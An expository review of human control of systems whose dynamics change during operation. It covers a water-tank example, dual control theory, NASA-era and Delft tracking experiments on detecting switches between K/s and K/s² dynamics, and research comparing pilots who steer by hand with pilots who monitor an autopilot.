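# Human control of systems whose dynamics change during operation

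## What it means for a controlled system to change

Engineering psychology, motor learning and control theory all study how people control a vehicle, machine or process that stops responding in the way they have learned to expect. Psychologists call this learned expectation an internal model. A driver, for example, knows roughly how far the car will turn for a given movement of the wheel, and a plant operator knows how long the temperature lags behind the heater. An internal model is reliable only while the system's response stays the same. The response can change because loads shift, parts wear, ice forms on wings, or engineers replace software while people are using it. In some newer systems, it changes because part of the system learns from its operator.

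The dynamics of a system are the rule by which its next state follows from its present state and the operator's action. A nonstationary system is one in which that rule changes over time, and not only the state. In symbols, the dynamics are

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t); θ) + noise

Consider a water tank that supplies a village. Here x(t) is the water level in centimetres at minute t, and u(t) is the number of turns by which the operator has opened the inlet valve. The function f is the rule, and θ (theta) stands for the parameters, the numbers inside the rule. For the tank the rule can be very simple:

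x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) − d + noise

Each turn of the valve adds b centimetres a minute, and the village draws off d. Let b be 2 and d be 10, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 1 cm. Five turns then add as much water as the village uses, so the water level stays constant apart from the noise.

The gauge the operator watches can move for four reasons. The first is a change of state under the same rule, as when she opens the valve to seven turns for a minute and the level rises from 100 cm to about 104. The second is noise, random variation in the output while the dynamics stay the same, which moves the gauge by a centimetre or so even when nobody touches anything. The third is a disturbance, a push on the state from outside. If a fire engine takes 15 cm from the tank in one minute, the level drops, but each turn of the valve still adds 2 cm a minute. The fourth is a change in θ.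 If limescale narrows the valve until each turn adds only 1.6 cm a minute, five turns bring in 8 cm instead of 10, and the level falls by 2 cm a minute.

After a disturbance, the operator can bring the level back and carry on as before, but after the limescale she has to relearn how far to turn the valve. Whether something is a disturbance or a change in the system depends partly on how long it lasts. If the village draws 12 cm for one minute, that is a disturbance, but if it draws 12 cm from now on, the system has changed, because d has changed and d belongs to θ.

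### Wind, ice and a tank that widens

A workable test is to imagine the operator repeating the same action in the same state often enough for the noise to average out. If the average result differs from what it used to be, the dynamics have changed. The test is difficult to apply because someone has to decide which variables belong to the state.

Brehmer and Nählinder's *Achieving what cannot be done* describes NEWFIRE, a simulation in which a player acts as fire chief and sends units across a forest of 18 by 18 squares. The paper counts a shift in the wind as a change of state. The program computes the fire's spread from a fixed model that includes wind, and the screen displays the wind's strength and direction. For a player who reads the weather report, the rule stays the same after the shift, but a player who overlooked it would see the same fire and the same units produce a different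 outcome, and could reasonably conclude that the rule had changed.

Control engineers deliberately use the ambiguity between a change in a system's state and a change in its dynamics. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, add a system's unknown parameters to its ordinary state and call the result the "augmented" state. A drifting parameter can likewise be treated as another state variable, and if its drift follows a fixed law, the nonstationary system becomes a stationary one with more variables. Whether the dynamics have changed therefore depends partly on how the system is described. For a human operator, the useful question is whether she can observe the variable that changed and has learned to allow for it.

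An engineer could treat the thickness of ice on a wing as a state variable, so that the dynamics stay the same as the ice builds up. But the dynamics have changed for a pilot who cannot see the ice and whose habits come from clean wings, because the same speed and stick position now produce less lift.

A system can also respond differently because it has entered a nonlinear range, even though none of its parameters has changed. Suppose the tank widens above 150 cm, so that a turn of the valve adds only 1 cm there. The shape of the tank was part of f all along, and the old response returns as soon as the level drops below 150 cm. An operator who has never worked above that level has as much to learn as if the valve had clogged, and she may be unable to tell which has happened until the level drops again.

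### Microworlds and their fixed rules

Much of the research on how people control complex systems uses microworlds, interactive computer simulations of a task such as running a factory or fighting a fire. Most of them keep θ fixed, for good experimental reasons. Early microworlds differed so much that nobody could compare their results (one of them, a simulated town called Lohhausen, had more than 2,000 variables). Funke (2001), in *Dynamic systems as tools for analysing human judgement*, recommends building them from a common stock of simple equations instead. In his example a participant sets two inputs, A and B, and watches two outputs, Y and Z:

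Y(t+1) = 2A(t)
Z(t+1) = 3A(t) − 2B(t) + 0.5Y(t) + 0.9Z(t)

Participants usually explore such a system first and then, in a second phase, steer it to a goal. The experimenter scores their knowledge by comparing the causal diagram they draw with the true one, and their control by how far the outputs stray from the goal. Both scores are easiest to interpret if the weights stay constant. If the weights changed, there would be no single true diagram, and a poor result in the second phase might only mean that what participants learned in the first no longer applied.

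The system is still "dynamic" in the psychologists' sense. If Y and both inputs are zero and Z stands at 100, Z falls to 90, then 81, then about 73, without any intervention. Funke calls this "eigendynamic". It is enough to satisfy the standard definition of dynamic decision making, which Gonzalez (2025), in *Complex Problem Solving and Dynamic Decision Making*, quotes from a 1992 article by the psychologist Berndt Brehmer. On Brehmer's definition, a person has to make many interdependent decisions, cannot pause to think, and faces a situation whose state changes partly by itself and partly in response to those decisions. Neither kind of change requires the rule to change. Gonzalez traces a similar distinction, between change from outside and change caused by earlier decisions, to Ward Edwards in 1962.

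A task can be called non-stationary even when the rule behind it never changes. Osman, Glass and colleagues (2017), in *Reward and Feedback in the Control over Dynamic Events*, use the term because their task's output changes from one moment to the next. Participants used three inputs to steer a number from 178 towards 62. One input raised the number, one lowered it and one had no effect. The equation behind the task stayed the same through all 140 trials. Experiments of this kind are good evidence on how people learn an unfamiliar rule under noise, but much weaker evidence on what people do when a rule they have already learned stops holding.

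### Kinds of change

In the same literature, *Dynamic decision making* (Dayan, Harvey and colleagues, 2012) describes a stronger notion of change, in which the consequences of an action can themselves change, abruptly or gradually, because of earlier actions or outside factors. This becomes a usable classification if we add changes that recur and changes that come from a machine learning from the operator. When old dynamics recur, the operator may relearn them faster, an effect that psychologists call savings. The tank example can illustrate each combination.

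| Source of the change | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the operator | A pump upstream fails and the pressure halves | Limescale narrows the valve | Pressure drops every evening |
| The operator's own use | She forces the valve and strips its thread | Heavy use wears out the seal | The pump weakens when it runs hot and recovers after a rest |
| A machine that learns from her | A controller installs new settings fitted to last month's log | A controller raises the valve's gain a little after each correction | A controller switches between settings for the day and night shifts |

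In the bottom row, unlike the others, the operator and the system both learn. Suppose that b has fallen to 1.6 and the operator has learned to hold the level with 6.25 turns. Meanwhile, an adaptive controller, an automatic controller that adjusts its own parameters during operation, has detected her extra turning and restored b to 2. Her 6.25 turns now bring in 12.5 cm a minute, and the level rises 2.5 cm a minute. Either correction alone would have held the level, but together they overshoot. This simultaneous learning is called co-adaptation.

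Whatever the source of a change, coping with it can involve three steps. Detection is noticing that the dynamics have changed, identification is working out the new dynamics, and modification is altering one's own way of controlling to suit them. The evidence for treating these as separate stages comes mainly from tracking experiments, but the tank example also suggests that one can happen without another. An operator who sees the level sinking can open the valve until the level holds steady, and so modify her behaviour without identifying what went wrong.

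### Why good control teaches little

She may also have trouble identifying it because she controls well. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, found a similar effect in the sugar factory, a classic microworld with a fixed rule. Participants hire between 100 and 1,200 workers and try to keep production at 9,000 tons. In units of 100 workers and 1,000 tons, output is twice the workforce minus the previous output, plus a random step on about two thirds of the trials. The full rule can be written as a table of 144 cells, one for each combination of present output and workforce. A participant who reaches 9,000 tons and keeps hiring 900 workers keeps seeing the same cell, except when a random step changes the output.

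Among 38 students, those who spent more trials on target in the second block of 30 had met fewer different cells (a correlation of −0.40). Those who had met more cells answered more questions about the factory afterwards (0.37). In the first block, when presumably hardly anyone knew the system yet, time on target was unrelated to the number of cells. In a second experiment, students whose target changed from block to block met more cells than students with a constant target (about 40 against 31) but answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 against 9.7 out of 24). Varied experience makes it possible to learn the rule, but people do not automatically learn it.

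Suppose the tank's level begins to sink by 2 cm a minute with the valve at five turns. Limescale may have cut b to 1.6, or the village may be drawing 12 cm a minute instead of 10. The readings are the same in both cases as long as the valve stays at five turns. The operator can tell the two apart only by moving the valve, because an extra turn adds 1.6 cm a minute if limescale is the cause and 2 cm a minute if the village is drawing more.

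How precisely she can estimate b depends on how much she moves the valve. If she fits a straight line to changes in level at different valve settings, the standard error of her estimate is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the square root of the sum of the squared valve movements, measured from their average. Suppose b is still 2. A skilled operator corrects each centimetre of error with half a turn, so with noise of 1 cm she moves the valve by about half a turn a minute. Over 20 minutes the squared movements sum to about 5, and the standard error is 1/√5, or 0.45. The difference she is looking for is 0.4, so she has learned almost nothing. Less noise would not help, because her corrections would also be smaller.

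If she instead aims alternately 2 cm above and 2 cm below the target, the valve swings between roughly three and seven turns. The squared movements then sum to about 85, and the standard error falls to 0.11, which is small enough to tell 1.6 from 2. With steady control, she would have needed 340 minutes to learn as much. However, she controls the level less accurately this way, and the mean squared error rises from 1 to 5.

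This trade-off is the dual control problem. The Soviet control theorist Feldbaum introduced the idea in *Dual control theory. I* (1960). *On a class of dual control learning systems* (Feldbaum, 1964) described a controller that mixes trial actions "of a cognitive nature" with actions that bring the system to the required state. A single action usually serves both purposes to some extent.

Bar-Shalom and Tse quantified this for a system of the same form as the tank, with an unknown b and two moves. They penalized the controller for squared deviations from the goal and for the size of its inputs, and averaged the total penalty over 10,000 simulated runs. In one case, b was as likely to be negative as positive, as if the operator did not know which way the valve opened. A controller that treats its best estimate of b, zero, as exact will leave the valve alone and learn nothing, for an average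 penalty of 24.10. The best first input, 1.67, was as likely to push the system the wrong way as the right way, but it reduced the average penalty to 17.60 because the controller could use what it learned from the first move to choose the second.

A controller may also use smaller inputs when b is uncertain, because a larger input makes the outcome more uncertain. In five of the seven cases that Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated, the best first input was smaller than the one a controller would choose by treating its estimate as exact. However, small inputs reveal little about b, so the uncertainty that justified them can persist. DTU Compute's lecture slides *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025) describe any learning under a purely cautious controller as "accidental". An exact solution would balance caution against probing, but Santamaría and Ram note that computing one is intractable except in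 a few special cases, because the number of variables grows with the number of decisions. One workaround is to add small perturbations to a cautious controller's output.

Whether the tank operator should probe depends on what she will have to do later. Twenty minutes of probing adds about 80 to her summed squared error. Suppose she does not probe, b has dropped to 1.6 without her knowing, and she then has to raise the level by 20 cm in one minute. She adds ten turns and the level rises 16 cm, which leaves her 4 cm short, for a squared error of 16. She also learns about as much about b from that one large move as she would have from the 20 minutes of probing. Probing in advance therefore makes sense only if the first large move has to be accurate.

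## Tracking tasks in which the vehicle's dynamics switch

The tank operator can take 20 minutes to find out whether her valve has changed, but a pilot whose stability system fails may have only a few seconds. In the 1960s, NASA funded laboratory experiments on how people control a simulated vehicle whose dynamics suddenly switch. These experiments, and some recent ones at Delft University of Technology, provide most of the evidence that people detect a change, identify the new dynamics and then modify their control. They also suggest that people do not always follow that order.

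Most of the experiments use a compensatory tracking task. The participant watches a dot on a screen and moves a small stick to keep it on a central mark. The dot's distance from the mark is the error, which is the difference between a moving target and the output of the simulated vehicle. The participant sees only this difference, so a drifting dot may mean that the target has moved or that the vehicle has. The experimenters build the target's path from several sine waves so that participants cannot easily predict it. Because the target never stops moving, the participant has to keep moving the stick. She therefore gets varied experience of the vehicle, which the tank operator lacked while holding the level steady.

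Engineers call the simulated vehicle the controlled element. In their shorthand for its dynamics, K is the gain, which is how strongly the vehicle responds to the stick, and 1/s stands for accumulation over time. With a K element, the stick's position sets the vehicle's position, as a mouse sets the position of a cursor. With K/s, the stick sets the vehicle's speed. The village tank is a K/s element because the valve sets how fast the level rises. With K/s², the stick sets the acceleration, as a thruster does on a spacecraft. Centring the stick does not stop a K/s² vehicle, so the operator has to push the other way to brake.

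### Why habits suited to K/s fail on K/s²

The engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues found that, in steady tracking, people adjust to each element so that person and vehicle together behave in roughly the same way. Their crossover model puts this in one line:

Yp(jω) · Yc(jω) ≈ ωc · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Here Yp is the person's response to the error, Yc is the vehicle's dynamics, ω is the frequency of the movement, j is the square root of −1, and τ is the person's delay. The crossover frequency, ωc, measures how strongly the person corrects. She can follow target movements fairly well if they are slower than ωc, but hardly at all if they are faster. The right-hand side is the formula for a K/s element with a delay, so with a K/s vehicle the person only has to move the stick in proportion to the error. With a K/s² vehicle, she has to respond mainly to how fast the error is changing, which engineers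 call generating lead.

Suppose an operator controls a K/s vehicle and, after a delay of 0.2 seconds, moves the stick to give a closing speed of 2 cm/s for each centimetre of error. An error of 1 cm almost vanishes within a second. If the vehicle then switches to K/s², the same stick movement produces an acceleration of 2 cm/s² for each centimetre of error instead. The vehicle reaches the target at high speed, and because of her delay she keeps pushing it the same way for another 0.2 seconds. It overshoots by more than the original error, and the same thing then happens in the other direction. Each full swing takes about 4.6 seconds and is about 2.4 times as large as the one before.

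Engineers measure how close a control loop is to this kind of growing swing by its phase margin. This is the extra lag, as an angle of the cycle, that the loop can bear before its corrections start to feed the oscillation. A K/s vehicle lags by 90° and a K/s² vehicle by 180°, and the operator's delay adds more. At the crossover frequency, which is 2 radians a second on the old vehicle and 1.4 on the new one, the margins are:

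K/s with the old habits: 180° − 90° − 23° = 67°
K/s² with the old habits: 180° − 180° − 16° = −16°

The operator can restore the phase margin by responding mostly to the error's speed. If she applies 2 cm/s² to correct each cm/s of that speed and only 0.4 cm/s² to correct each centimetre of error, she adds about 84° of phase lead and raises the margin to 61°.

*Modeling the Human Operator's Detection of a Change in Controlled Element Dynamics* (Barragan, 2023) reports a similar loss of phase margin in a simulation tuned to the behaviour of real participants. When the vehicle switched from roughly K/s to roughly K/s² and the simulated operator did not adapt, the margin fell from 52.8° to −24.6°. In the opposite switch, the loop stayed stable with a margin of 143°, but its crossover frequency fell from 2.33 to 0.36 radians a second, so it followed the target poorly. If the operator does not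 adapt, a switch to the harder vehicle therefore soon produces a large error, while a switch to the easier one does not.

### The first seconds after a switch

The crossover model uses averages over long periods of steady tracking. Van Ham (2021) explains in *Adaptive Manual Control* that people adapt to a switch too quickly for such averages to capture the change, so researchers in the 1960s worked with the error from moment to moment.

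Young, Green and colleagues (1964), in *Adaptive Dynamic Response Characteristics of the Human Operator in Simple Manual Control*, started with the simplest element, K. They changed its gain among 1, 2, 4 and 8 and sometimes reversed its direction, so that pushing the stick right moved the vehicle left. Their circuit changed the dynamics only at moments when the change would not make the dot jump. They averaged the error over many switches, then subtracted the average error measured during stretches without a switch, to separate the effect of the switch from that of the moving target. They published results for two well-trained participants who knew that changes would come.

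After an increase in gain, the error rose quickly, but the participants began to correct it within 0.3 seconds and brought it back to normal in one or two seconds. After a reversal of direction, the error rose sharply for about half a second before it fell. After a decrease in gain, the error grew only slowly, and the participants again adapted in one or two seconds. When gain and direction changed together, the participants corrected the direction first and then the gain. Young and colleagues concluded that adaptation consists of detection, identification and modification. They inferred these stages from the error curves, as nobody had yet measured them separately.

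Miller and Elkind (1967), in *The Adaptive Response of the Human Controller to Sudden Changes*, did measure two of them. Their three participants controlled K/s vehicles with gains of 10, 2, −2 and −10, and released a button on the stick when they noticed a switch. The accompanying model assumes that a trained operator who moves the stick expects a particular change in the error's speed:

expected change in error rate = −K × change in stick position

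If the observed change differs from the expected one by too many standard deviations, the operator detects a switch. She then tries each vehicle she knows until one fits what she has seen.

According to van Ham, the model detected changes on average about 0.4 seconds before the participants did, which is roughly the time a person needs to decide and react. The participants always identified increases in gain and reversals correctly, but they mistook almost half of the decreases for reversals. This is probably because a stick movement has only a fifth of its expected effect when the gain drops from 10 to 2, so the target's own motion can easily hide or reverse that effect. The model misidentified most of the same runs. Shared mistakes are better evidence for a separate identification stage than shared successes, because any sensible procedure would get the easy cases right. However, the participants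 only had to choose among four vehicles they already knew, which is much easier than working out unfamiliar dynamics.

### Weir and Phatak's three phases

*Model of Human Operator Response to Step Transitions in Controlled Element Dynamics* (Weir and Phatak, 1967) uses recordings by Jerome Elkind and his colleagues to describe how the operator's hand moves after a switch. The recordings cover switches among K, K/s and K/s², some with a reversal of direction. The model divides the response into three phases.

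After a switch, the operator at first controls the vehicle as if its dynamics had not changed. NASA's Melvin Sadoff had already observed this retention in pilots in 1962. In a switch from K to K/s, it lasted about half a second. During this time, the error develops as in the worked example above, because the operator is applying old habits to new dynamics.

Once the operator has noticed the change, she makes large and rapid corrections. Weir and Phatak compared them with time-optimal control, the fastest possible way of bringing both the error and its speed to zero. On a K/s² vehicle, this means pushing the stick fully one way and then, at exactly the right moment, fully the other way. If full stick gives an acceleration of A, the moment to switch comes when

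error rate = −√(2 · A · |error|) × (sign of the error)

Suppose the vehicle is at rest 4 cm from the mark and the acceleration A is 8 cm/s². The operator accelerates towards the mark for 0.71 seconds, which covers 2 cm and brings the vehicle to 5.7 cm/s. She then brakes for another 0.71 seconds and stops on the mark. If she brakes late, she overshoots and has to accelerate back towards the mark and brake again.

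When error and speed are both small, the operator settles into steady control suited to the vehicle's new dynamics, and the crossover model applies again.

The large corrections may also help the operator identify the vehicle's dynamics. After a sudden reversal of the stick, the error jumps if the vehicle is K, its speed jumps if the vehicle is K/s, and its acceleration jumps if the vehicle is K/s². A single movement can therefore both reduce the error and reveal the dynamics. Feldbaum described this double role for actions in dual control.

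In the five recordings of switches among the simple elements, the operators adapted within about three seconds. The stick traces for K/s² show the long full pushes that the model describes, in one case with almost no overshoot. But these are single runs rather than averages, and two of the five came from operators who were probably not well trained. Weir and Phatak regarded even one clear case as enough to establish time-optimal control as a useful limit, which is a low standard of proof. The recordings are good evidence that people change their way of controlling abruptly rather than gradually, but much weaker evidence that the corrections are usually optimal. The model also omits how long retention lasts and how far the operator pushes the stick, both of which are needed for a prediction.

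In a harder series, the vehicle switched from K/s to the unstable K/(s(s − a)), whose speed doubles every 0.69/a seconds if left alone. The recordings covered values of a from 0.2 to 1.3, or doubling times from about 3.5 seconds down to half a second. The operators lost control in about half of the runs. Weir and Phatak suggest several causes: too large a value of a, a target that happened to mislead the operator, or a dot that reached the edge of the display, so that the operator could no longer see how large the error was. Even without a switch, a skilled operator often loses control of such a vehicle after 20 to 30 seconds when a is 2.

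The surviving runs in this series came closer to time-optimal control than those with the easier vehicles. The difficulty of the task may have forced the operators to control better, but they also had more practice by then and knew what kind of vehicle would come next.

The operators' expectations could also mislead them. In the two recordings where the direction of control stayed the same after the switch, they first reversed the stick anyway and corrected themselves shortly afterwards. Other switches in the same session did reverse the direction, and missing one of those reversals could mean losing control. A needless reversal caused only a brief error, so the operators may have reversed first as a precaution.

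### Adapting before noticing

People can modify their control before detecting a change, at least if detection means being able to report it, so the three stages do not always follow one another. In two earlier experiments that Weir and Phatak cite, operators adapted within two or three seconds even when they were not aware of any switch. After a small reduction in gain, operators noticed the change only long after they had finished adapting to it.

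van Ham found something similar in Delft in a switch from roughly K/s to roughly K/s². Participants pressed a button when they thought the dynamics had changed. Their stick movements changed almost at once, although some of the presses came 40 to 50 seconds later. The measure of stick behaviour was a crude one, a simple linear regression, and some participants may have waited until they were certain or been too busy tracking to press. Even so, a press clearly does not mark the moment when the hand begins to adapt. There may be two kinds of detection, a fast one that acts on control and a slower one that reaches awareness. Or the hand may need no detection at all, if it simply responds to a growing error and its speed.

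### How large an error people treat as a change

In 1969, A. V. Phatak and George Bekey proposed a rule for how operators detect a change in dynamics. They had participants control a simulated vertical take-off aircraft whose stabilizing feedback could fail, leaving the aircraft with one of several sets of dynamics that were harder to control. In their model, the operator remembers how large the error and the error rate usually become, and detects a failure when either exceeds a limit. The operator then identifies the new dynamics through a series of yes-or-no decisions as the two values cross further limits. Phatak and Bekey set the detection limit for the error rate at twice the highest rate seen in normal tracking, and used the same number as the limit for the error.

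Five decades later, van Ham, Pool and Mulder tested the rule for detection in *Predicting Human Control Adaptation from Statistical Variations in Tracking Error* (2022). Six students with tracking experience kept a simulated aircraft's pitch on target in a stationary simulator. Each completed 16 runs of about a minute and a half, and in each run the aircraft's dynamics switched from roughly K/s to roughly K/s² after 33 to 44.5 seconds. The students pressed a button on the stick when they noticed the switch, with a median delay of 6.6 seconds. Three presses came before the switch, and one student missed a switch.

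The students detected switches after much smaller errors than Phatak and Bekey's rule requires. Only one of their detections followed an error or error rate beyond the rule's limits, which were about 16 degrees and 16 degrees a second in this task. The standard deviations in normal tracking were about 1.3 degrees and 2.6 degrees a second, so the limits were 12 and 6 standard deviations. The rule would have missed 92.7% of the switches in the recorded runs.

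van Ham and colleagues then looked for a better limit. Below 2.5 standard deviations, the rule gave only false alarms, because ordinary tracking produces errors of that size before long. Well above 4, it missed many of the switches. The best compromise was 3.9 standard deviations, or about 5 degrees of error and 10 degrees a second. At this limit, the rule signalled a change too early in 9.38% of the runs and missed the switch in 11.5%. These are the errors of the rule, not of the students.

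| | Too early | 2.2 to 7.4 seconds after the switch | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' button presses | 6.25% | 50.0% | 42.7% | 1.05% |
| Rule at 3.9 standard deviations | 9.38% | 46.9% | 32.3% | 11.5% |
| Phatak and Bekey's original limits | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 92.7% |

The rule at 3.9 standard deviations reproduces the students' overall pattern fairly well. However, van Ham and colleagues chose the limit to fit these same runs, and similar percentages do not prove that the rule and the student responded to the same event in a given run. The poor result for the original limits is less damaging than it looks, because Phatak and Bekey derived them from different vehicles. The new test suggests that the limits for error and error rate must each be scaled to that measure's normal variation in the task. Error and error rate also depend on the target's motion, and the students were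 consistently quick to detect a switch with some target patterns and slow with others.

### A model without identification

Ronald Hess's adaptive pilot model of 2009 combines detection and modification in a single calculation. It applies to pursuit tracking, in which the display shows the target and the vehicle separately. The simulated pilot has two gains, one for errors in position and one for the vehicle's speed. At each moment the model compares the speed the pilot wants, R, with the vehicle's actual speed, V:

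x = (|R| − |V|)², with a minus sign if the vehicle is moving faster than wanted

The model smooths x and changes its control when √|x| reaches three times its usual size. It then raises or lowers the speed gain in proportion to x until the mismatch has shrunk. If the speed gain rises, the model also adds 0.35 times that increase to the position gain. The model has no list of possible vehicles and no step in which the pilot works out which one she has. If people adapt in this way, they can change their control without identifying the vehicle, just as the tank operator opens the valve until the level holds.

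In *Using the Hess Adaptive Pilot Model for Modeling Human Operator's Control Adaptations*, Jakimovska, Pool and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Hess's model and largely reproduced the original simulation. To fit the model to recordings of ten people who had learned pursuit tracking for the experiment, they had to add a human reaction delay and remove several of Hess's restrictions. One restriction prevented adaptation from being triggered before the vehicle changed, so the original simulation could not produce a false alarm. Another prevented the model from lowering the position gain, although a person who goes from K/s to K/s² should lower it while raising the speed gain.

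With these changes, the model described the transition from K/s to K/s² for some participants. Jakimovska and colleagues could make it trigger only for people whose crossover frequency was above 0.9 radians a second before the switch, and four of the ten were below that. People who correct gently already have larger errors before the switch, which may be why it stands out less. The model failed for the opposite switch, from K/s² to K/s, because tracking did not become distinctly worse and so did not set off the trigger.

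Barragan studied this opposite switch with 15 participants and a pursuit display. In the last 30 seconds of each run, their errors were about as small as in runs with the same vehicle throughout, so they had evidently adapted in both directions. The rule that best predicted their button presses depended on the direction of the switch. From K/s to K/s², it was a limit on the error, which classified 88.9% of the runs correctly. From K/s² to K/s, it was a limit on the vehicle's acceleration, which classified 99.4% correctly. Acceleration probably matters in the second case because an operator used to K/s² makes large, quick stick movements to start and brake, and these change the speed of a K/s vehicle abruptly.

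Both figures are weaker evidence that the rules predict when people notice a switch. A run counted as correct if the rule signalled at any time between the switch and the end of the run, and the rules predicted the actual delays poorly. A rule that assumed a switch in every run would have been right 60% of the time. Still, Barragan's result makes it unlikely that people detect changes only by the size of their errors. They also seem to notice that the vehicle no longer responds to the stick as expected, which is closer to Miller and Elkind's model than to Phatak and Bekey's.

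### Moving cabs and expected changes

The figure of about three seconds for adaptation comes mostly from experiments in which people sat still. Sadoff came closer to flight conditions by having skilled pilots track a pitch angle in a simulator cab that could move, while he simulated failures of the systems that stabilise an aircraft or damp its motion. When the cab was stationary, most of the adaptation times that Weir and Phatak report from his data were between three and six seconds. When the cab moved with the simulated aircraft and the pilot used a centre stick, errors after a damping failure were usually larger and adaptation took longer. A side stick with an arm support greatly reduced the effect, which suggests that the motion disturbed the pilot's arm, but the cause was not established. Weir and Phatak accepted that their model apparently does not apply to a moving cab with a centre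 stick, and that this limits its use for the in-flight failures they most wanted to understand.

The participants also knew that the dynamics might change, and most had practised with the vehicles they would meet. In the experiment of van Ham and colleagues, every run contained a switch, always in the same direction. Barragan included 12 runs without a switch among each participant's 30, but the participants still had to watch for one. A pilot who has flown for years without a failure has less reason to suspect the aircraft, and may at first blame a growing error on gusts or her own flying. The experiments therefore probably show close to the fastest adaptation people can manage.

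Fast feedback also helped, because participants saw the effect of a stick movement almost at once, whereas the operator of a slow chemical process may wait an hour. They had only one axis to control, and no adaptive controller was also adjusting to the switch, as one might in an aircraft. Most importantly, they had a hand on the stick and could compare each movement with its result, which a person who only watches an autopilot cannot do.

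## Controlling by hand and monitoring an autopilot when the system changes

Autopilots now do much of the steering, so pilots often have to notice a change in an aircraft they are only watching. Researchers have compared steering with watching since the 1960s, with conflicting results. In simple tracking tasks, people who steer usually notice a change in dynamics sooner than people who watch. But in one simulated landing, pilots noticed faults sooner when the autopilot was flying.

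*Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures* (Ephrath and Young, 1981) reports two of the tracking experiments summarised in *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight* (van den Eijkel, 2023). In one of them, participants who steered noticed a change in dynamics after about a second. Others, who watched a replay of the steering group's error, took three to five times as long. A third group watched the same replay while moving a stick that had no effect, believing they were steering, and took about 50% longer than the people who really steered.

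In the other experiment, each participant took all three roles, and the useless stick worked until the experimenters disconnected it two seconds before the change. When participants were steering, they noticed the change within a second in about 70% of runs. With the disconnected stick, they needed three to five seconds to reach the same percentage, which was no better than when they only watched. The two experiments gave different results on how much it helps to move a stick that does nothing, but in both, the people whose movements had an effect noticed the change fastest.

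The watchers were also at a disadvantage because the error on their screen came from someone who was already adapting to the new dynamics. That adaptation removed part of the evidence of the change before they saw it.

### Faster by hand, but with more misses

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, removed this handicap. Five students in flight training followed a moving target with a cursor in two dimensions, or watched a simulated autopilot do it. On each axis, the cursor's dynamics were a mixture of K/s and K/s²:

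Yc = (1 − a)/s + a/s²

Normally a was 0.3, so the stick mainly set the cursor's speed. In a simulated failure, a jumped to 0.9, and the stick mainly set the cursor's acceleration. For movements at 2 radians a second, this increases the cursor's lag from 102° to 167°, which leaves very little phase margin. Each 150-second run contained four to six simulated failures. Participants pulled a trigger when they noticed one. The computer restored the normal dynamics when they responded, or after six seconds if they had not.

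The autopilot was a fixed rule with a gain and a time delay. Wickens and Kessel chose the delay so that the autopilot's normal error matched the participant's own. The autopilot did not adapt after the system changed, so participants monitoring it saw a larger error than they would have seen in a replay of a person steering.

The participants detected changes considerably faster when they steered, but they also missed more of them. When they had no other task, they reported 48% of the changes within six seconds when steering and 69% when monitoring. All five caught more changes as monitors, although for two of them the difference was small. They raised false alarms at similar rates, pulling the trigger in 12% of the six-second intervals without a change when steering and 14% when monitoring. A difference of a fifth of all changes is substantial if each one might mean a failing aircraft, although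 Wickens and Kessel call manual detection only slightly less accurate, based on an index that combines detections and false alarms.

The recordings suggest why steering made people both faster to respond to a change and more likely to miss it. After a change, participants who steered began to move the stick faster before they pulled the trigger, and those who sped up more tended to respond sooner. Wickens and Kessel concluded that these participants noticed the change partly through proprioception, the sense of the position and force of one's own limbs. This information was useful only for the first second or two. After that, participants had to rely mostly on the screen, where their own corrections had already reduced the error. A person who steers can therefore adapt so well that little error remains for her to notice, like the operators in the earlier tracking experiments who adapted without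 being aware of a switch. Evidence builds up more slowly for someone monitoring an autopilot, but she makes no corrections that would reduce it.

It is less clear that the feel of the stick is what helps people detect a change. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, describes a later experiment in which Kessel and Wickens compared a stick that resisted the hand with one that did not. They expected detection to be worse without the resistance, but it was not. People may rely on the position of the hand instead of force, or on knowing the command they have just given. Gawron also describes a 1980 experiment in which mental arithmetic impaired detection by monitors but a second tracking task did not. For people who steered, the second tracking task was more harmful than the arithmetic. This suggests that people use different information in the two roles, but it is weaker evidence that those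 who steer get theirs from the muscles.

### Practice carries over in one direction

In the five-person experiment, everyone practised both roles, so what they learned by steering might have helped them as monitors. Kessel and Wickens (1982) separated the roles in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* by dividing 18 students into three groups, which trained for three days and then worked for another three. One group steered and then monitored, another monitored and then steered, and a control group monitored throughout.

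During the first three days, the students who steered detected changes both faster and more accurately than the monitors. A conference version of the study, Kessel and Wickens's *The Internal Model*, combines the two measures into one score:

score = 10 × accuracy index − detection time in seconds

On this score, the advantage of steering was about five times as large as in the earlier experiment. The people who monitored did about as well as before, so the increase came from better detection by those who steered. Kessel and Wickens suggest that alternating between the roles had taught the earlier participants to rely too much on the screen, but they did not test this directly.

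When the groups changed roles, the students who had steered first were better monitors than students who were monitoring for the first time. Practice at monitoring helped much less with steering. The benefit lasted only the first day, and the overall difference was not statistically reliable. The control group gained nothing from its first three days of monitoring, so the students who had steered first probably did not do better just because they were used to the laboratory.

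A plausible reason is that steering teaches people how the cursor responds to a known input. A monitor sees the cursor move but has to guess what the autopilot did to move it. Kessel and Wickens add that a controller can test a suspicion by making a deliberate movement, as the tank operator does when she gives the valve an extra turn. A monitor cannot do this without taking over. But the groups had only about six members each, and the study does not show how long the benefit lasts after someone stops steering.

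### Faults in the guidance

A. R. Ephrath and R. E. Curry reported the opposite result in 1977 from an aircraft simulator experiment. According to Gawron, 15 professional pilots made landing approaches with no outside visibility, in calm air or in gusty tailwinds. The autopilot controlled both the aircraft's course and its pitch, only one of them, or neither. In some approaches, a fault slowly led the aircraft off the correct path. Pilots took longer to notice the fault when they were controlling the affected axis by hand. They missed some faults on axes they controlled by hand, but none on axes the autopilot controlled. Ephrath and Young later compared these results with the tracking experiments.

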